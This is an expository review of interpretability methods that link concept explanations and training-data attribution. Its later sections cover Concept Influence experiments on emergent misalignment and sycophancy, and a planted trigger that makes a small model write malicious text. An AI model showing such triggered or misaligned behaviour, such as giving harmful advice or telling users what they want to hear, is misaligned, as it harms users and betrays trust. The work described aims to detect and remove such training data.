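Concept bottleneck models seem easier to test, because researchers can set a concept's score directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) sets all the concepts to their true values and checks whether accuracy rises. Accuracy rose for three designs but fell sharply for one whose last layer reads class information from graded scores. A low leakage score cannot replace this test. In *Measuring What Matters*, one design had almost no leakage only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

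Training can also make a network use concepts that it would otherwise ignore. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, chose 22 units near its output, and trained it to predict the right bird species when those units were set to the true values of 22 concepts. The loss did not require the units to predict the concepts. Even so, a unit was higher for a picture with its matching concept than for one without it about 81% of the time, and supplying true concept values improved the network's predictions.

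## One prediction explained both ways

When a network's last layer is linear, we can explain the same logit either by training examples or by concepts, because both explanations expand the same weight vector θ. We can also combine them in a table that splits each training example's contribution by concept.

### The same weights written twice

At a stationary point of a last layer with an L2 penalty, the weight vector for a class is a sum over the training activations:

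θ = Σ α_i a_i.

Now take concept vectors c_j that are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and all stand at right angles to one another. If there are as many of them as the layer has activations, they span the space, and

θ = Σ β_j c_j, where β_j = θ·c_j.

Putting the first sum into the formula for β_j gives

β_j = Σ α_i (a_i·c_j).

The weight of a concept is therefore a sum over training examples. An example adds a lot to this weight if its coefficient is large and its activations have a large component along the concept vector.

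The concept vectors also split the similarity between a training example and the test input:

a_i·a_t = Σ_j (a_i·c_j)(c_j·a_t).

Multiplying by α_i splits the example's representer value into one number per concept:

α_i (a_i·c_j)(c_j·a_t).

These numbers form a table with a row for each training example and a column for each concept. Each row sums to that example's representer value, each column sums to that concept's contribution β_j (c_j·a_t), and the whole table sums to the logit.

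Such a table could help with a common problem of explanations by example. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) points out that people may not understand why a model treats two examples as similar. If both show something red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model uses the shape. The columns would separate the two, provided that one concept vector stood for colour and another for shape.

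### Two examples and two concepts

In the earlier two-point example, the training points have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and coefficients 0.5 and −0.5. The test input has activations (0.8, 0.6) and a logit of 0.1. The concept vectors are c_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and c_2 = (1, −1)/√2, and their inner products with the test activations are 0.99 and 0.14. The entry for the first training point and first concept is 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.99 = 0.35.

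| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Representer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Example 2 | −0.35 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Concept's contribution | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The row totals show that one example raises the logit and another lowers it, while the column totals show that one concept accounts for the whole logit. Both are correct because example 2 lowers the logit only through concept 1, whose total is zero, and raises it slightly through concept 2.

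This happens because both training points resemble the test input mainly through concept 1. The first point's similarity of 0.8 splits into 0.7 and 0.1, and the second point's similarity of 0.6 splits into 0.7 and −0.1. The two shares of 0.7 are multiplied by opposite coefficients, so they cancel.

The trained model ignores concept 1, as the column totals suggest. Removing this direction from the test activations leaves the logit at 0.1. But if we delete example 2, keep example 1's weight in the loss unchanged, and retrain, the weights become (0.5, 0) and concept 1 contributes 0.35 of the 0.40 logit. A column can therefore sum to zero either because no training example involves the concept or because the examples' contributions cancel. If they cancel, changing the data could make the model use the concept. The new contributions exactly match the first row of the table because the two training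 activations are at right angles. Otherwise, example 1's coefficient would change too.

### Where the table breaks down

The tidy result in this illustrative example comes from the choice of concepts. The vector c_2 points in the same direction as θ, and a vector in that direction always accounts for the whole logit. If we use the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the diagonal entries are 0.4 and −0.3 and the rest are zero, so the two concepts contribute with opposite signs, as the examples do. The row totals are the same for any orthonormal set we choose.

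*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the axes of the last layer in this way. It splits the logit of the predicted class into one contribution per activation, then adds these activations to an empty model, largest contribution first, until the model predicts the same class as the original. The median number required was 1 for a ResNet-50 and between 3 and 7 for three other image classifiers. Adding the largest contributions first favours the predicted class from the start, which helps keep these numbers low. A training example would pass the same test even more easily. As we saw, with a ReLU and definite labels, the label alone determines the sign of a representer value, so, bias aside, one example labelled with the predicted class is always enough unless its similarity to the test input is zero. Reproducing the class therefore shows little about how much of the logit a few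 activations or examples account for.

In practice, sets of concepts rarely span the space. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* describes how an earlier method, interpretable basis decomposition, deals with this.

As described in this 2022 paper, the method trains a classifier to detect each labelled concept and uses the classifier's weights as the concept vector. A greedy algorithm then picks concepts for each class and writes θ as a weighted sum of their vectors plus a residue. The residue has its own column in the table, and the rows still sum to the representer values.

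Concept vectors also usually overlap, and then there is more than one way to fill in the table. For example, the concepts could be (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. Interpretable basis decomposition splits the weights. Since θ = (0.5, −0.5) equals the first vector minus 0.71 times the second, the contributions are 0.8 and −0.7. Vielhaben and colleagues split the test activations instead. Since (0.8, 0.6) equals 0.2 times the first vector plus 0.85 times the second, the contributions are 0.1 and 0. Both pairs sum to the correct logit of 0.1, but the second concept contributes −0.7 under the first method and nothing under the second. The two methods agree when the concepts are orthonormal.

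The most serious limit is that the table requires a linear head. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* notes that interpretable basis decomposition works on the layer just before the logits, while TCAV can use any layer. At an earlier layer, the head is usually nonlinear, so there is no single θ to expand. We can still split the logit's slope along a concept vector among the training examples, because the logit is a sum over those examples and so its derivative is too. Yeh and colleagues' 2018 paper splits heat maps in the same way. These slopes describe how the logit would respond to a small change, and they don't add up to the logit.

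The column totals are not ConceptSHAP values either, because those divide an accuracy among the concepts. The completeness method also thresholds and rescales its concept scores, then passes them through a fitted nonlinear map, so it has no coefficients β_j.

### The two methods side by side

The table below compares the two methods of Yeh and colleagues as they published them.

| | Representer points | Completeness-aware concepts |
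|---|---|---|
| Terms of the sum | One per training example, adding up to a logit | One per concept, adding up to the completeness score |
| Exact part | The sum, at a stationary point with an L2 penalty | The division of the score, if the calculation covers every subset of concepts |
| Fitted part | The last layer, if training didn't include the penalty | The concept vectors and the map g |
| Data | The training inputs, with their labels or the original network's outputs | Labelled inputs for finding the concepts, and others for scoring them |
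| Scope | One prediction, although the coefficients α_i apply to all of them | The whole model or one class |
| Next step | Correct, relabel or remove examples and retrain | Edit a concept in the input or the activations and watch the output |
| Check | Compare the refitted network with the original, then delete examples and retrain | Compare with random vectors and with the model's own outputs, then edit the concept |

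The available data may settle the choice between the two methods. Someone who downloads a network without its training set can't compute representer points for it, but can still look for concepts using other labelled pictures of the same kind.

Explanations by training examples and by concepts can look much the same to a user. Poché and colleagues point out that unnamed concepts are easiest to convey through examples. *When more precision is worse* (2026), a study set on a railway, even told its participants that concept-based explanation shows dataset images that activate the AI in a similar way to the classified image. A row of pictures may therefore mean that these images shaped the weights or only that they share a direction in the activations. Users need to know which, because relabelling the pictures makes sense only if they shaped the weights.

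There is no common score for ranking the two kinds of explanation. *Objective criteria for explanations of machine learning models* (2021) proposes separate criteria for feature importance, sets of features and training samples. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging models that compare an image with stored prototypes, recommends checking each link in an explanation separately. An explanation can pass one check and fail another. The checks are whether removing the highlighted region lowers the similarity to the prototype, whether removing the prototype changes the prediction, whether experts find the prototype meaningful, and whether clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

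### Which explanations help people?

Few studies have compared the two kinds of explanation directly. The closest is *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), in which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on a spurious signal, a mark in the picture unrelated to the breed. Participants saw TCAV scores, training images ranked by influence functions, heat maps, or predictions alone. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals.

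Participants rated the classifiers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the flawed classifiers. With a warning, only the TCAV group did, giving them a median rating of 2. The median was 3 for the groups with ranked training images or heat maps and 4 for the group with predictions alone. The TCAV group's median for sound classifiers was 3, only one point higher than for flawed ones. People who saw ranked training images gave both sound and flawed classifiers a median of 3, with or without a warning.

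This result favours concepts, but only when someone already suspects the right one, because TCAV tests concepts that a person has chosen. In a separate analysis of hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues found that the top-ranked training images did contain a clue, since more of them carried the signal when the model relied on it. But to see this, a user has to inspect a test image with the signal and know what to look for. The study used influence functions, so we can't assume that representer points would do equally badly.

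Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, got the opposite result for concepts found automatically. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks. Because they generated the images, they could change one attribute at a time and measure its effect on the network. They then asked 240 participants which of five attributes, such as colour or leg position, mattered to the network, and kept the answers of 192.

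Participants who saw 50 images sorted by the network's logit were right 81% of the time, while those who saw concepts from a variant of ICE were right only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The concept display highlighted regions of images, so it couldn't separate colour from shape, which occupy the same region. One participant expected the legs to stand out if they mattered, but the whole animal was highlighted. The concepts may also have been poor, since even the five that Sixt and colleagues selected correlated with the logit at only 0.21 to 0.34. The sorted images were random inputs shown with the network's outputs, so their success isn't evidence for training-example attribution, but any more complicated explanation should do better than they did.

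Geng and colleagues tested whether people could learn to predict a classifier's output. Their 465 participants first studied images with the classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, then predicted its output on new images without help. The table gives their average accuracy in percent over three sessions.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
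| None | 68 | 89 | 86 |
| ACE | 69 | 86 | 80 |
| CRAFT | 61 | 89 | 78 |
| VisionLogic | 85 | 98 | 84 |

People shown explanations from ACE or CRAFT did hardly better than people shown only examples with predictions. VisionLogic's explanations helped much more on the husky and wolf task, which was meant to reveal a bias in the classifier. VisionLogic blurs parts of an image until a chosen activation falls below a threshold, then highlights the part responsible. This direct test may have made its explanations more useful, but the study doesn't separate the test's effect from that of other differences between the methods. None of the explanations helped on the fox task, where people had to understand the classifier's failures.

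The choice of examples may also matter. *I-CEE* (2023) selects training images to suit each user's expertise. Simulated users predicted a model's decisions better with these images than with the alternatives, but results from simulated users are weak evidence about real people.

### Correcting a model's mistakes

Predicting a model's output is a different task from making good decisions with its help. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) studied decision-making with 705 participants. Of these, 363 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right. Some had no help, some saw the model's answer, some also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and some could edit those concepts and see the answer change.

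On the emails, people were 76% accurate without help, 81% with the model's answer alone, and 83% with concepts, whether or not they could edit them. On the sparrows, they were 73% accurate without help, 79% with the answer alone, 82% with fixed concepts, and 83% with editable ones. Concepts did not give a statistically reliable overall gain over the answer alone in either task. The model alone would have scored 80%, so people with concepts did only slightly better than someone who always accepted its answer.

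Concepts helped people resist some of the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Participants were also more likely to edit concepts that had been detected incorrectly. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of these and 5% of the correctly detected ones.

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, reliably above the 79% for the answer alone, but those who chose to edit may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues argue that motivation can't be the whole explanation, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference on the emails. They suggest that concepts help most when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to see. The two tasks differed in both respects,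 so we can't tell which mattered more.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) also finds no statistically significant gain in accuracy from letting people edit concepts, and warns that doing so can lead to too much trust. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a similar risk with explanations by example, which often made people rely more on a model's predictions even when these were wrong.

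There is less evidence from clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants at six hospitals, clinicians found the explanations useful in 75% of cases. In a study of prostate scans, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly. In another, seven radiologists reported better understanding and more accurate scoring with interactive concepts. These studies had different designs and didn't compare concepts with training examples. *Deep Prototype Learning* found only one study that measured clinicians' decisions with and without prototype explanations, and it had ten participants.

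*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) showed the same 24 people heat maps, concepts and prototypes. It used mock-ups to control how each explanation looked, so its results are evidence of how people experience the formats, but not of how well people would predict or correct a real model.

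## Tracing concepts back to training data

The table in the previous section splits each training example's contribution to a logit by concept, but it requires a linear head and treats the lower layers as fixed. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) use influence functions to estimate which training examples strengthen a concept in the model's activations, rather than which make a particular output more likely. Their method works at any layer.

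### Why one answer leads back to its own words

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss on the answer is the sum of the tokens' cross-entropies, so its gradient describes which weight changes would make those exact tokens more likely. Even in a harmful answer, many tokens only name the subject or serve a grammatical function. Training examples with the same words tend to push the weights in the same direction, so they get high scores, while an example that expresses the same attitude in other words may get a low score.

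Kowal and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model they had fine-tuned on a dataset containing biased and false opinions. When asked how to take revenge, the model recommended a weapon, but its answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. The training examples that most influenced this answer were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers traced the concept "evil" instead, the top examples were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

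A user looking for the source of a fact often wants training examples that share its wording. But someone who wants to stop a model from giving harmful advice needs the examples that led it to do so, whatever words they contain.

### From an output to a concept

An influence function uses the gradient of the test loss to turn an estimated change in the weights into a change in the loss. Concept Influence replaces that gradient with the gradient of c·a_t, the test input's activation along a concept vector c:

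score of example i = −∇(c·a_t)·H⁻¹g_i.

As before, g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i and H is the Hessian. A positive score means that giving the example more weight would strengthen the concept on this test input. The vector c can come from labelled examples, as in TCAV, or from a sparse autoencoder.

Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their formula for ordinary influence functions but omit it from their formula for Concept Influence. Without the minus sign, the highest scores would go to the examples that weaken the concept.

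Like ordinary influence scores, these don't add up to the quantity they explain, which here is the concept's activation.

### What the faster versions drop

Computing gradients and inverse Hessians takes a lot of computation in a model with billions of weights, so Kowal and colleagues simplify the score in several steps. Let J_t be the matrix of derivatives of a_t with respect to the weights, and J_i the same matrix for a_i, the activations on training example i. Let d_i be the gradient of that example's loss with respect to a_i. By the chain rule, the gradient of c·a_t is J_tᵀc, and the part of g_i that passes through the chosen layer is J_iᵀd_i.

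First, they replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which gives

−c·(M d_i), where M = J_t J_iᵀ.

This leaves out the other training examples' resistance to a change in the weights. Koh and Liang's experiment with handwritten sevens showed that this omission can change which examples appear helpful. The score also excludes changes that training makes to the weights above the chosen layer, because those changes can't alter a_t. It still depends on the current values of those weights through d_i.

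The matrix M is a kernel. It measures how much a training step that changes the activations of example i also changes those of the test input. The next step replaces M with the identity matrix too, leaving

−c·d_i.

The test input has now disappeared, so every prompt gets the same ranking. The loss of information is easy to see if the layer computes a(x) = Wx. Then M is the identity matrix multiplied by x_i·x_t, and the score before this step is

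−(c·d_i)(x_i·x_t).

A training example's full score is a coefficient times a similarity (the kernel), as in a representer value, and the simplification keeps only the coefficient. Suppose the test input is (1, 0), and two training examples have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9. Their scores are 0.3 and 0 with the kernel, but 0.3 and 0.9 without it. The simplification therefore ranks the second example first, although a training step on it wouldn't change the concept's activation for this test input.

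A further step avoids computing d_i. Let a(x_i, y_i) be the activations for a training prompt x_i with its training answer y_i, and a(x_i, y_i′) those for the same prompt with the answer the model itself would give. The projection difference is

c·[a(x_i, y_i) − a(x_i, y_i′)].

This formula comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues about directions that represent character traits. Kowal and colleagues write that c·d_i is proportional to this projection difference, but the sign is wrong. Gradient descent moves against d_i, so −c·d_i should correspond to the projection difference. This second error cancels the missing minus sign in the first formula, so the final score is correctly positive when the training answer expresses more of the concept than the model's own answer.

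"Proportional" is also too strong. The relation would be exact if the loss were half the squared distance between the two sets of activations. With cross-entropy, d_i depends on the head and the predicted probabilities. Suppose a linear head has weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two possible answers and gives each a probability of 0.5. If the training answer is the first, −d_i is (0.5, −0.5), so training lowers the activation along c = (0, 1). But the activations for the text with the first answer may still have a larger second entry than those for the text with the other answer. The derivation doesn't rule this out, so we have to judge the projection difference by how well it works.

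The simplest version, the vector filter, also leaves out the model's own answer and scores each example by c·a(x_i, y_i). Suppose two training answers have projections of 5 and 4 on the concept vector, while the model's own answers to the same prompts have projections of 5 and 1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the projection differences are 0 and 3, which correctly suggests that the model has more to learn from the second.

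### Removing the examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow field makes a model behave badly in others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of four datasets: biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers ranked the training examples with each method, removed those at the top or the bottom, retrained, and scored the new models.

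Concept Influence was the best method for controlling "evil" in Qwen on all four datasets. Training on the full set of code examples produced an evil score of only about 1, but training on a subset selected by the methods produced a score about ten times as high. The two fast methods beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice. On the maths problems, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, perhaps because a wrong calculation doesn't sound evil.

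For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, so comparing each training answer with the model's own helped identify the examples that would make it more sycophantic. On Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse for both traits than the methods that use a concept vector. The insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned, so it couldn't be used to test the methods on that model.

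These experiments are good evidence that the rankings are useful, because they measure the behaviour of retrained models and the judge scores answers without using the concept vector. However, half of each dataset is harmful, so any method that recognises harmful text should do well. The comparison with influence functions is also uneven, because the influence-function queries used one or five of the model's worst answers, while a concept vector usually summarises many examples of a trait.

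Reducing a trait by removing many examples doesn't validate the score of any single example. Two methods can both do this and still disagree about which examples matter most. The scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, and a weaker one on the medical advice dataset.

The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 of the examples from the opinions dataset.

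| Method | What it computes for each example | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradient of the loss | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Gradient of the loss | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Activations for two answers, one of which the model must write | 142 |
| Vector filter | Activations for one answer | 57 |

The first two times exclude computing the inverse Hessian. At these rates, a million examples would take the vector filter 16 hours and Concept Influence almost two weeks. The two fast methods also need only the original model, so developers can use them to check a dataset before training on it.

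Another experiment used OASST1, a collection of assistant-style conversations written by people, in which 2 to 3% of the data points are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When Kowal and colleagues trained only on the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 on the instruction test, and its evil score was 0.8. This is impressive for the method that needs the least compute. But the evil score generally rose with the amount of data, so we would need to compare this with a random 5% to know how much the filter contributed.

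### Scores for groups of examples

A list of influential examples doesn't show what they have in common, so Kowal and colleagues group training examples by the sparse autoencoder features they activate and add up the scores in each group. The descriptions of the revenge answer's top examples, such as "tax relief", refer to these groups. The autoencoder belongs to a Gemma model, not Qwen, so the groups show how Gemma represents the texts, which may differ from what Qwen learned from them.

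The top group under Concept Influence, about the history of slavery and race relations, had a score nearly 2,000 times that of the top group under influence functions. This ratio means little, because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss. Multiplying the concept vector by ten would multiply the ratio by ten.

The retraining test is more informative. When the researchers removed whole groups from the opinions dataset, Concept Influence again controlled the evil score better than influence functions did, especially when they removed between 25 and 80% of the examples. But removing whole groups also removes harmless examples. The top 20% of groups under Concept Influence covered 70% of the training examples, although only half of the examples were harmful.

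### Models with built-in attributions

Steerling-8B, the language model of Madsen and colleagues, doesn't need a concept vector fitted after training, because its concept vectors are part of the model. It splits the activations before the last layer into three parts:

a = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of the vectors for about 33,700 named concepts, and u is a weighted sum for about three times as many unnamed ones. The remainder is ε. Each logit is therefore θ·k + θ·u + θ·ε. After the later stages of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to a token. The model learns the named concepts from labels that another model attached to about 11 billion short pieces of text.

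Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89% of the predictions of the final, instruction-trained model, measured by the size of these three terms. This figure includes the unnamed concepts. For example, if the named concepts contributed 1 to a logit, the unnamed ones 8 and the remainder 1, concepts would account for 90% of the logit, but the named concepts for only 10%.

To find related training text, the system averages the model's activations over a piece of its answer and searches for the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. These vectors come from a different, smaller model, so a trained network first translates the query into that model's space. Madsen and colleagues argue that retrieval is meaningful if the similarities reflect the model's own representations, and that this is guaranteed when retrieval and prediction use the same encoder. This system uses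 two different encoders, so the guarantee doesn't apply. In a test of the search, the correct text was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the compressed index works, but the queries were themselves stored texts, so the test didn't evaluate the translation.

Even a perfect search for similar training texts wouldn't show which texts caused an answer. A text can closely resemble the answer but have made no difference to it, for instance if the training set contained many similar texts. Texts that don't resemble the answer can also affect it, as the wrong maths solutions affected Qwen's answers on other subjects.

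It is hard to isolate how much the concept layer reduces performance. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the mean for five comparable models. Those models used more computing power and different data. For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models on the same data with and without the concept layer, and found no penalty that grew with scale. But this trend may look too favourable, because the concept layer takes up most of the weights in the smallest models and lowers their performance. They kept the remainder ε because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

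In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) build the link to training data into the model's predictions. Their PRISM models compute each logit as a sum of contributions from a few learned prototypes, plus a remainder. Training keeps each prototype close to the activations of real training text. With 1.6 billion parameters and the same amount of training, PRISM matched an ordinary model's average benchmark score when trained on one collection of web text and fell 2.4 percentage points short when trained on another.

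Because each token uses few prototypes, Ley and colleagues can store a short record for every training example and compute influence scores from these records. On a model with 124 million parameters, this was 470 times as fast as a standard approximation of influence functions. They also suppressed 86 prototypes linked to sexual content, out of 16,384 in total. The average sexual content score fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no loss of text quality, so the prototypes affect the output. We don't know whether deleting the training examples near them would have the same effect, because retraining could also change which prototypes the model uses. Ley and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

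### Do the old faults return?

Concept Influence depends on a concept vector, so it can be unreliable when the vector is. In the necktie example, replacing one picture changed the vector for "striped" from (1, 1)/√2 to (1, 0). Suppose training on one example pushes the activations by (1, 0), and training on another pushes them by (0, 1.5). With (1, 1)/√2 as the concept vector, −c·d_i is 0.71 for the first example and 1.06 for the second, so the second ranks higher. With (1, 0), the values are 1 and 0, so the first ranks higher.

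A wrongly named vector is harder to notice. The group about slavery and race relations ranked first for "evil", and in the opinions dataset nearly all of its influence came from harmful examples. But if the "evil" vector responds partly to the subject, the same filter might remove honest history from another dataset. Retraining can reveal this only if someone also tests what the model has lost.

The context in which a vector is computed also matters. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then compared the gradient for "QZXBT" in the model's responses with two possible attribution targets. In three training runs, the target computed where "QZXBT" occurred in responses had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with this gradient. The target computed with "QZXBT" at the start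 of a reply had a similarity of about zero in two runs and −0.11 in the third.

One way to avoid choosing a concept in advance is to look for directions that are new after fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues trained a tiny story-writing model to produce malicious text whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. They compared sparse features from before and after this training and found new directions without using any knowledge of the tag. When they used these directions as concepts, the training examples with the tag ranked near the top, and the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a random order. This is promising, but half of the training examples contained the tag, and a real dataset might contain only a few such examples.

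Concept Influence can also rank an example highly for almost any concept because its gradient is very large, since the score multiplies by g_i. Nautiyal found that ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the planted behaviour, matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. He didn't test Concept Influence, but the same comparison would show how much its rankings depend on the concept.

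Attribution with concept vectors can also fail when tested by retraining. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a method similar to the projection difference on preference data, which is pairs of answers with one marked as better. The method measures how the model's activations changed during preference training, then looks for pairs whose answers differ in the same direction. In the work that introduced the method, removing 30,000 pairs eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour, but removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy in the 2026 test.

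The paper attributes the behaviour to many examples that each contribute a little. The cause may instead lie earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that sycophancy in the open models it examined was largely established before preference training, which often had little or no further effect. If that is true here too, even a perfect ranking of the preference data would not identify the source. An attribution method always ranks some examples highest, even when removing them would change nothing.
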